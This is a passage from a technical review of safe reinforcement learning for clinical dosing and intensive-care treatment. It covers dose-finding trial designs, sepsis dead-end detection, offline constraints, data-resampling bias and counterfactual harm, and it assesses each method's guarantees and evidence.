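where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the toxicity estimate, Φ converts this estimate into a probability, and τ is the highest acceptable probability of toxicity. ν is larger when the trial has more participants, so that the guarantee covers all of them together. For 48 participants after the first three and a 5% chance of any unsafe dose, ν is 3.08. Suppose τ is 30% and the model puts a dose's toxicity at about 7% (μ = −1.5). With σ = 0.4, toxicity could be as high as 39%, so the dose fails. With σ = 0.3, it could be at most 28%, so the dose passes.

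Chien and colleagues prove that, with approximately the chosen probability, no participant's risk of toxicity exceeds τ, unless the trial stops early. The proof assumes that the true toxicity function comes from the model's prior distribution. In a small trial, the guarantee depends heavily on that prior. Counting reactions alone, 20 participants would have to take the same dose without a reaction to establish a risk below 30% with the same confidence, so a trial of 51 participants could not do this for even three doses.

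If no dose passes the test, SAFE-T gives the lowest dose, and it ends the trial after this has happened a set number of times. Stopping the trial is therefore the safe default, and the lowest dose is only a temporary one.

Suppose SAFE-T is making its final recommendation with a toxicity limit of 30% and a minimum effectiveness of 50%. One dose has a toxicity of 10% and works for 60% of patients, while a higher one has a toxicity of 25% and works for 63%. With equal weights and squared terms, SAFE-T's formula gives the lower dose a score of 0.13 and the higher one −0.11. SAFE-T therefore recommends the lower dose, even though both are within the toxicity limit and the higher one works slightly more often.

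Chien and colleagues compared SAFE-T with the 3+3 rule, the continual reassessment method (CRM) and C3T in 18 simulated scenarios, with 51 participants in two subgroups of about equal size. The 3+3 rule is a simple method that treats participants in groups of three and stops after too many reactions. CRM fits a toxicity curve, and C3T is a learning method that also distinguishes subgroups. SAFE-T gave the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best method, in 16 scenarios. It did equally well on the accuracy of the final dose. The 3+3 rule was safer in some scenarios but often stopped too early to find a good dose.

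The same dose can be safe for one subgroup and toxic for another. In one such scenario with 201 participants, 3+3 and CRM gave the more sensitive subgroup far more unsafe doses than the other. C3T did so mainly when the sensitive subgroup was small. SAFE-T kept unsafe doses low in both subgroups, whatever their sizes. SAFE-T can share data between subgroups, but doctors have to define them before the trial, so it cannot protect patients with an unrecognised sensitivity.

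A further test allowed any dose within a range, rather than only doses from a fixed list. In three of the eight subgroups across four scenarios, between 21% and 26% of the doses were unsafe. None of the scenarios came from the model's prior, so these results show how much the guarantee depends on its assumptions.

*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SEEDA, an older method that also maximises effectiveness while keeping toxicity within a limit with high probability. Chien and colleagues object that SEEDA begins by trying every dose in turn, which no real trial could do.

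### The trial as a sequence of decisions

At the level of a whole trial, dosing is a full MDP, because each result changes what the doctors know before the next decision. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) treats a whole trial as one episode. The state records the current dose and the number of patients and dose-limiting toxicities at each dose. After every three patients, the agent lowers the dose, keeps it or raises it by one level. Lowering it below the lowest level ends the trial early, with no recommended dose. If the trial reaches its planned size, a fixed statistical rule chooses the final dose, assuming that toxicity never falls as the dose rises.

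The agent earns 1 point for a correct final dose and loses 1 for a wrong one. In the main version, it also loses 0.05 points for each DLT, so choosing the correct final dose instead of a wrong one offsets the penalty for 40 DLTs. The table compares the agent with four standard designs in simulated trials.

| Method | Correct final dose | DLTs per trial | Patients given an unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
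| Agent with DLT penalty | 56–57% | 6.5–7.0 | 18–19% |
| Agent without penalty | 60–61% | 9.1–9.8 | 32–36% |
| Standard designs | 59–60% | 8.2–8.4 | 27–29% |

With the penalty, the agent caused fewer DLTs but chose the right dose less often. It also wrongly stopped 2% to 4% of trials, compared with less than 1% for the standard designs. Yuan does not claim that the agent is better, and the penalty sets no limit on how many patients may receive an unsafe dose.

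*SDF-Bayes* (2021), a method for trials of drug combinations, does use a limit, and its results show what a designer gains by loosening it.

| Toxicity limit during the trial | Wrong recommendations | Rate of DLTs | Violations of the standard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 17% | 0% |
| 25% | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 26% | 26% | 0% |
| 35% | 20% | 30% | 2% |
| 40% | 19% | 32% | 19% |

Each step up to 35% makes the recommendations clearly more accurate. The last step improves accuracy by only one percentage point, while violations of the standard limit rise from 2% to 19%. A strict limit during the trial may also harm later patients, because a wrong recommendation affects everyone who takes the drug afterwards.

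A trial's rules can make early decisions irreversible. In the simulations by Lee, 45 patients enter in groups of three, the dose can rise by at most 3.5 units between groups, and it can never fall. If the first dose is 1 and the MTD is 40, reaching the MTD takes at least 12 of the 14 possible increases, so the doctors can keep the dose unchanged at most twice. Raising the dose too fast is worse, because when the current dose turns out to be too high, the protocol keeps it there and continues to enrol patients until there have been at least five DLTs or all 45 patients have received their dose.

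Such a trial lacks the safe default action that the order of doses would otherwise provide. Lee's two proposed methods for estimating toxicity located the MTD most accurately in four of seven simulated scenarios, but better estimates cannot undo an overdose under this protocol. The software published with the paper lets users remove the restriction so that the dose can be lowered.

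## Sepsis, HIV and intensive care

Intensive care rarely offers a safe default action. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can collapse. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Withholding these treatments or giving too much can kill the patient. The worst-case rule may therefore forbid every option, as with the drug whose level had to stay in a narrow range.

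An agent cannot experiment freely on patients who have sepsis or HIV or are in intensive care, so most researchers train it on past hospital records (*offline* reinforcement learning). The safety of the learned policy then depends on the safety rule and on whether researchers can tell from the records what a different treatment would have done.

### States beyond rescue

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and a *rescue state* as one from which some choice of treatments is certain to lead to recovery. Most patients in intensive care are probably somewhere between the two. A dead-end is much worse than a state that is merely not viable. The strained state in the treatment example is not viable under the no-failure rule,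 but it is not a dead-end, since four in five such patients get through the day without kidney failure if the doctor withholds the drug.

To find dead-ends, Fatemi and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Let Q_D(s, a) be the highest expected total reward after treatment a in state s. Then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that later treatment can achieve, and a state is a dead-end exactly when this probability is 1 for every treatment a. Because a patient can die only once, the probability of death equals the expected number of deaths, so a chance constraint on death is equivalent to an expected-cost constraint.

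Fatemi and colleagues then cap how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end at the next step with probability λ or more, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For a treatment with an 80% risk, the cap is 20%. They prove that a policy meets this condition if

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

for every state and treatment.

The cap excludes treatments that are certain to fail, but it does not limit the risk over the whole course. Suppose the treatment example used kidney failure instead of death. The high dose for an ill patient carries a risk of at least 10%, so the policy may choose it on up to 90% of ill days. For a strained patient, withholding the drug carries a 20% risk, so the policy may withhold it at most 80% of the time and must give a more dangerous dose otherwise. A policy that uses both maximums causes kidney failure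 in about 20% of courses, compared with 16.7% for the policy that ignored safety.

Sometimes no policy can meet the cap. If each of 25 treatments has a 97% risk of death, the policy may choose each with a probability of at most 3%. These probabilities add up to at most 75%, but they must total 100%. The cap therefore makes more sense as a warning about particular treatments than as a complete rule for choosing them. Fatemi and colleagues use it as a warning, and their system flags treatments but leaves the decision to the doctor.

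### Red flags in the records

The system's training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The data included 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour periods, and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state, a second estimated the risk of death, and a third estimated the chance of recovery as a check.

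The system raises a red flag when the median treatment has an estimated risk of death of at least 25% and an estimated chance of recovery of at most 75%. In a true dead-end the risk of death is 100%, so a red flag does not show that rescue is impossible. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors not to read the flags as exact dead-ends or use them to deny anyone treatment.

Fatemi and colleagues checked the flags on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whom were in the training data. A red flag lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of those who died (about 92 patients) and 0.5% of those who survived (about 13), so roughly one in eight patients with a long-lasting flag survived. They also report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Those rates correspond to about eight patients who died and five who survived.

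The system also classified as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died. In a smaller sample of 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, the two groups looked alike until shortly before their first flag, and the model rated other treatments as safer than those the doctors chose. If the model is right, some of the deaths were avoidable, but this comparison relies on the model's own estimates. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the system on another hospital's records or ask doctors to review the treatments it advised against.

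A later version aims to give earlier warnings. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average outcome with the average over the worst share α of outcomes, the *conditional value at risk*. If 3% of patients in some state die and α is 10%, the worst tenth of outcomes includes all the deaths, so the risk counts as 30%. The new system warned 10 hours earlier on average than the old one and detected 20% more cases. When the outcome is either death or survival and the estimates are exact, a smaller α has the same effect as a lower alarm threshold, so the earlier warnings are valuable only if false alarms do not increase too much.

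### Why the doctor chose the treatment

Doctors often act on information that the records omit. Killian and colleagues give the examples of a patient's lifestyle and insurance status, and a doctor may also notice that a patient looks very ill. If this information also predicts the outcome, a good treatment can look harmful.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but doctors can see that half of them are sicker. Without a vasopressor, 40% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others would die. The drug reduces both risks by a quarter, to 30% and 7.5%. Doctors give it to 400 of the sicker patients and 100 of the others. Of the patients who receive it, 25.5% die, compared with 16% of those who do not. An agent trained only on these records would wrongly estimate that the drug increases deaths, and more records of the same kind would increase its confidence in that estimate.

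In the dead-end study, Fatemi and colleagues count the last record of a patient who did not survive as the death, even if the patient asked to stop treatment or staff had disconnected life support. Doctors may reduce treatment because they already expect a patient to die. The records then show the reduction before the death, so the lower dose can look like the cause.

### A limit on each patient's loss

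An agent that treats patients itself avoids this bias, because it chooses each treatment using only the information it has recorded. But it then has to explore on patients. Earlier work on conservative exploration requires the agent to do nearly as well as a baseline policy on average over all episodes so far. Good results for the first hundred patients can then pay for a reckless experiment on the next one. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, set a limit for each patient instead. With high probability, every episode must satisfy

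Σₜ max{V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ), 0} ≤ η.

Here V(s) is the expected reward from following the baseline from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a first and then following the baseline. The maximum in the formula prevents a good decision later in the episode from cancelling out a bad one. The agent updates the baseline after every episode, using cautious estimates from all the data so far. Once it has learned that a treatment works well, it therefore cannot withhold that treatment merely to experiment.

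In the treatment example, suppose the baseline gives low doses to an ill patient and no drug to a strained one. For a strained patient, the baseline is worth 3 points and a low dose today is worth 1.5, so the low dose uses 1.5 points of the budget. With η = 3, the agent could give the same patient two such doses, although each raises that day's risk of kidney failure from 20% to 50%. The high dose for an ill patient uses none of the budget, because it is worth 5.5 points and the baseline only 5. The rule limits lost reward rather than harm, so it protects patients only if the reward penalizes death or organ damage heavily enough, which brings back the problem of choosing a penalty.

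The agent explores until its estimated loss exceeds η/2 and then follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. If it always explored from the first day, it would often exhaust the budget before reaching the later stages of the illness and would never learn about them. Xu and colleagues therefore have the agent record the state in which it stopped exploring. It follows the baseline for the next patient until that state occurs, and then resumes exploring. The exploratory pieces from several patients form one complete exploratory episode.

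Xu and colleagues prove that the agent keeps to the limit with high probability and that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that any policy can get from any state to any other within half an episode on average, which is impossible when patients can die. It also assumes that no single action loses more than η/2, which is hard to believe in intensive care. The regret bound is also of little use, because for a problem the size of their own sepsis test it is more than 300 million times the largest possible loss.

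That test used a simulator with 750 patient states and 25 treatments, which other researchers had built from MIMIC-III hospital records. Over 50,000 simulated patients, the agent kept to the limit "most of the time". Two comparison methods broke it far more often, and the regret of all three leveled off at similar rates. Because the agent chose its own treatments, hidden reasons for a choice could not bias what it learned about the simulator, but such reasons in the hospital records could already have distorted the simulator itself.

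The HIV test also used simulated patients. The agent chose a combination of two drugs every five days for 1,000 days. With three different budgets, its best episode earned between 3.72 and 3.84 million points. Ordinary Q-learning reached 3.82 million, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which gives low value estimates to actions that are rare in the data, reached 3.75 million. These differences are about the size of the reported errors, so the main benefit was fewer violations than ordinary Q-learning. Side effects were part of the reward, so the agent could accept more of them in exchange for better control of the virus. A hospital that wanted to limit side effects would need a separate cost function for them.

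### Staying near recorded practice

OGSRL, a framework for learning from records, has such a cost. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, first estimate from the records how patients respond to treatment. Their agent then looks for the policy with the highest reward in this model, subject to two kinds of constraint:

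- A classifier called the *guardian* marks combinations of patient state and treatment that lie outside the range of the records. The expected discounted number of these combinations must stay below a limit.
- A physiological safety cost penalises oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Its expected total must also stay below a limit.

CQL discourages only unusual treatments, but a series of familiar treatments can bring a patient into a state that the records do not cover, where the model's predictions are unreliable. The guardian therefore checks states as well as treatments. It cannot replace the physiological cost, because doctors may often have given a harmful treatment.

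Both constraints limit averages. This matters much more for the physiological cost than it would for death, because low oxygen can last or recur. Suppose a stay has 18 four-hour steps and the limit is an average of one step with low oxygen. One patient in ten could then spend ten steps with low oxygen, long enough to damage the organs, while the others have none. A chance constraint that allowed low oxygen in at most 5% of patients would forbid this.

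Yan and colleagues prove that a policy trained with slightly stricter limits is safe in reality, and close to the best policy the data support, with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ. β is the permitted chance of leaving the range of the records within a given number of steps, and δ is the chance of a statistical error. With both at 1%, this probability is at least 94%. The proof assumes that the safety costs are known and that patients in similar states respond similarly.

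It also needs far more data than any hospital has. One error term shrinks with the square root of N · h^(2n+m), where N is the number of recorded steps, n the number of patient measurements, m the number of doses and h the width of the window within which the method treats patients as similar. With 13 measurements, two doses and h = 0.5, reducing this term to 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 80 billion steps. The sepsis data contain at most 340,000. A separate formula for the guardian sets the data requirement too low. With a margin of 0.01, it gives only 13 recorded pairs of state and treatment for 95% confidence, which cannot be enough to map a space with 15 dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual form of such a bound, would give about 15,000.

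The evidence for OGSRL therefore comes mainly from its test on 18,923 stays in MIMIC-III. The table shows the estimated mortality under each policy and how often its choices matched the doctors'.

| Method | Estimated mortality | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded care | 6.32% | – |
| CQL | 4.86% | 79% |
| CQL with guardian | 5.53% | 91% |
| Learned model with safety cost only | No estimate | Almost 0% |
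| Learned model with guardian only | 2.32% | 57% |
| OGSRL (learned model with both) | 1.38% | 55% |

Without the guardian, the agent that planned with the learned model chose treatments doctors almost never gave, so that agent needs the guardian. Adding the guardian to CQL, however, raised estimated mortality. Compared with recorded care, OGSRL reduced the share of states with low oxygen or low urine output.

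Yan and colleagues describe the result as a 78% reduction in estimated mortality. No patient has received the treatments that OGSRL recommends, and unrecorded reasons for treatment could bias the estimate. The guardian checks whether doctors have given a treatment to patients with similar records, but not why they gave it. In the vasopressor example, doctors give the drug as often as they withhold it, so the guardian would accept a policy that withholds it from everyone.

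### Between two visits

A patient's oxygen can fall dangerously and recover between two recorded measurements. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, therefore apply a whole-course chance constraint to every moment of treatment:

Pr(xₜ is safe for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − α,

where xₜ is the patient's condition at time t. Staff can see the patient only a limited number of times. At each visit, the agent chooses how to treat the patient until the next visit and when that visit should take place.

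To protect the patient between visits, the agent must meet a stricter limit at each visit. Suppose, for illustration, that blood pressure must not fall below 65 and can drop by at most 3 points an hour. A patient at 71 then needs another visit within two hours, while one at 80 can wait five. Real patients are less predictable, so Wang and colleagues allow a small risk at each visit.

They prove that suitably strict limits at the visits keep the patient safe throughout with high probability, and they also give guarantees for learning from a finite set of records. In their computer experiments, flexible timing improved both safety and the effect of treatment compared with equally spaced visits. The model assumes that the treatment process does not affect anything the model cannot predict, including unobserved changes in the patient's body. In real records, a doctor may have noticed one of these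 changes and adjusted the dose in response. The agent could then mistake the effect of the change for that of the dose.

### When averaging reverses cause and effect

Researchers can also introduce such errors when they prepare the data. Doctors act at irregular times, but most learning methods are designed for regular time steps, so researchers often average the records over fixed intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines how this averaging affects the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin.

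To prevent later measurements from influencing earlier decisions, researchers commonly match the treatment in each hour with the measurements from the hour before, but this can reverse cause and effect. If a nurse measures high blood glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin rate at 10:24, the increase looks like a response to the glucose level between 9:00 and 10:00, and the high reading looks like a result of the increase. This reversal affected more than 70% of such pairs of measurements and treatments, even with one-hour intervals. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

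Frost and colleagues then measured the effect on treatment in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They used 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. The time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. A moderately skilled agent acted as the doctor and generated the training data. The researchers trained three learning algorithms on the original data or on resampled versions, with 50 training runs for each combination.

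The agents trained on four-hour averages all did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original data. A standard method for evaluating policies from records did not reveal this. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as these agents actually achieved, though its predictions were fairly accurate with the original data.

The trial did not enforce any of the three safety rules, since dangerous glucose levels only lowered the reward. But it isolates the effect of timing well, because the simulated doctor had no information that the data left out. It may overstate the damage in real hospitals, because decisions in the simulator were never more than two hours apart, so a four-hour average always mixed several, and their timing did not depend on how ill the patient was. Frost and colleagues also did not test methods that plan with a learned model, as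 OGSRL does. Their results are still a reason to distrust the mortality estimates for sepsis, because both the dead-end study and the OGSRL study used four-hour steps.

### Better on average, worse for some

A correct estimate of average harm still does not show which patients would have done better with another treatment. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome (30 points), but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to one quarter.

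They define the harm rate of treatment a, compared with a reference treatment a′, as

HR = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x),

where Y(a) is the outcome that a patient in state x would have after treatment a. The agent maximises the outcome minus β times the harm rate. This is a penalty and not a constraint, although Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm rate under further assumptions. The comparison covers only the immediate outcome at each step, so an operation that hurts today and helps next month can count as harm.

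Nobody can observe how the same patient would fare under both an old treatment and a new one. Suppose the new treatment lowers mortality from 50% to 40%. It may save 10 patients in every 100 and harm none, or it may save 50 and kill 40 others who would have survived the old treatment. Both produce the same death rates, so even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them. A limit on the probability of death therefore does not limit the rate of individual harm.

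Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation ρ between a patient's two possible outcomes. If both outcomes follow normal distributions, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where r and r′ are the average outcomes, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the averages are 10 and 9 and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is 13% for ρ = 0.9, 36% for ρ = 0 and 40% for ρ = −0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values, which is sensible, but a hospital could hardly promise a limit of 20% on this basis.

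They also assume that the records contain every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. They tested the method in simulations and on a set of HIV records, where they found it could help balance effectiveness against side effects. They could check the harm rate directly only in the simulations, where they knew both outcomes for every patient.

### A simulator for each patient

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate simulator from each patient's records, so that policies can be tested on patients who respond differently to the same treatment. Each simulator combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network that corrects their errors, and it predicts the patient's condition after any length of time. Random variation in the simulator grows with the time since the last decision, and its standard deviation is twice as large after four hours as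 after one.

The sepsis version uses MIMIC-III and has six patient measurements and three adjustable treatments. It uses organ function as the reward and blood lactate, a warning sign of poor circulation, as a separate safety measure. A second version covers acute low blood pressure. Researchers can compare fixed treatment times with flexible ones, and policies for a whole population with policies for a group or a single patient. Wang and colleagues found that both choices materially affected the results.

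MedGym is a benchmark and does not enforce a safety rule. It makes comparisons fairer because every policy is tested on the same simulated patients, and it reports safety for the whole course of treatment. But each real patient received only one course, so the simulator's predictions for any other course depend on its equations and on what the network learned from that one record. If doctors raised the dose for a reason they did not record, the resulting error becomes part of the simulated patient, and a policy can exploit it without appearing less safe. The data for low blood pressure are synthetic, so that version is further removed from real patients.

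### From records to patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested their policies in a prospective trial with people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment for sepsis as retrospective. According to the review, such systems are acceptable as advice for doctors, but stronger evidence is needed before the systems act unsupervised.

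Testing a policy on records from other hospitals rules out only some kinds of bias. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for steroid treatment on one intensive-care database and validated it on another. Such a test can show that a policy does not depend on the habits of a single hospital. But if doctors everywhere give steroids to patients who look sicker than their charts indicate, both databases contain the same bias. The study also used 24-hour steps, six times as long as the steps that did so much damage in the simulated insulin trial.

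A randomised trial removes the bias because chance decides who receives which treatment. It can also be a form of safe exploration if doctors consider all the options acceptable. According to the 2026 review, trials have not settled whether patients with sepsis should receive generous or restricted fluids early on. An agent could choose between the two at random without giving anyone a treatment that doctors know to be worse. It would learn nothing about doses outside that range, where the records also contain the least data.

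The size of such a trial depends on how wrong the estimates from records are. If OGSRL lowered mortality from 6.32% to 1.38%, about 240 patients per group would be enough to detect the difference at 5% significance and 80% power. If the true relative reduction were 10% instead of 78%, the trial would need about 22,000 patients per group.
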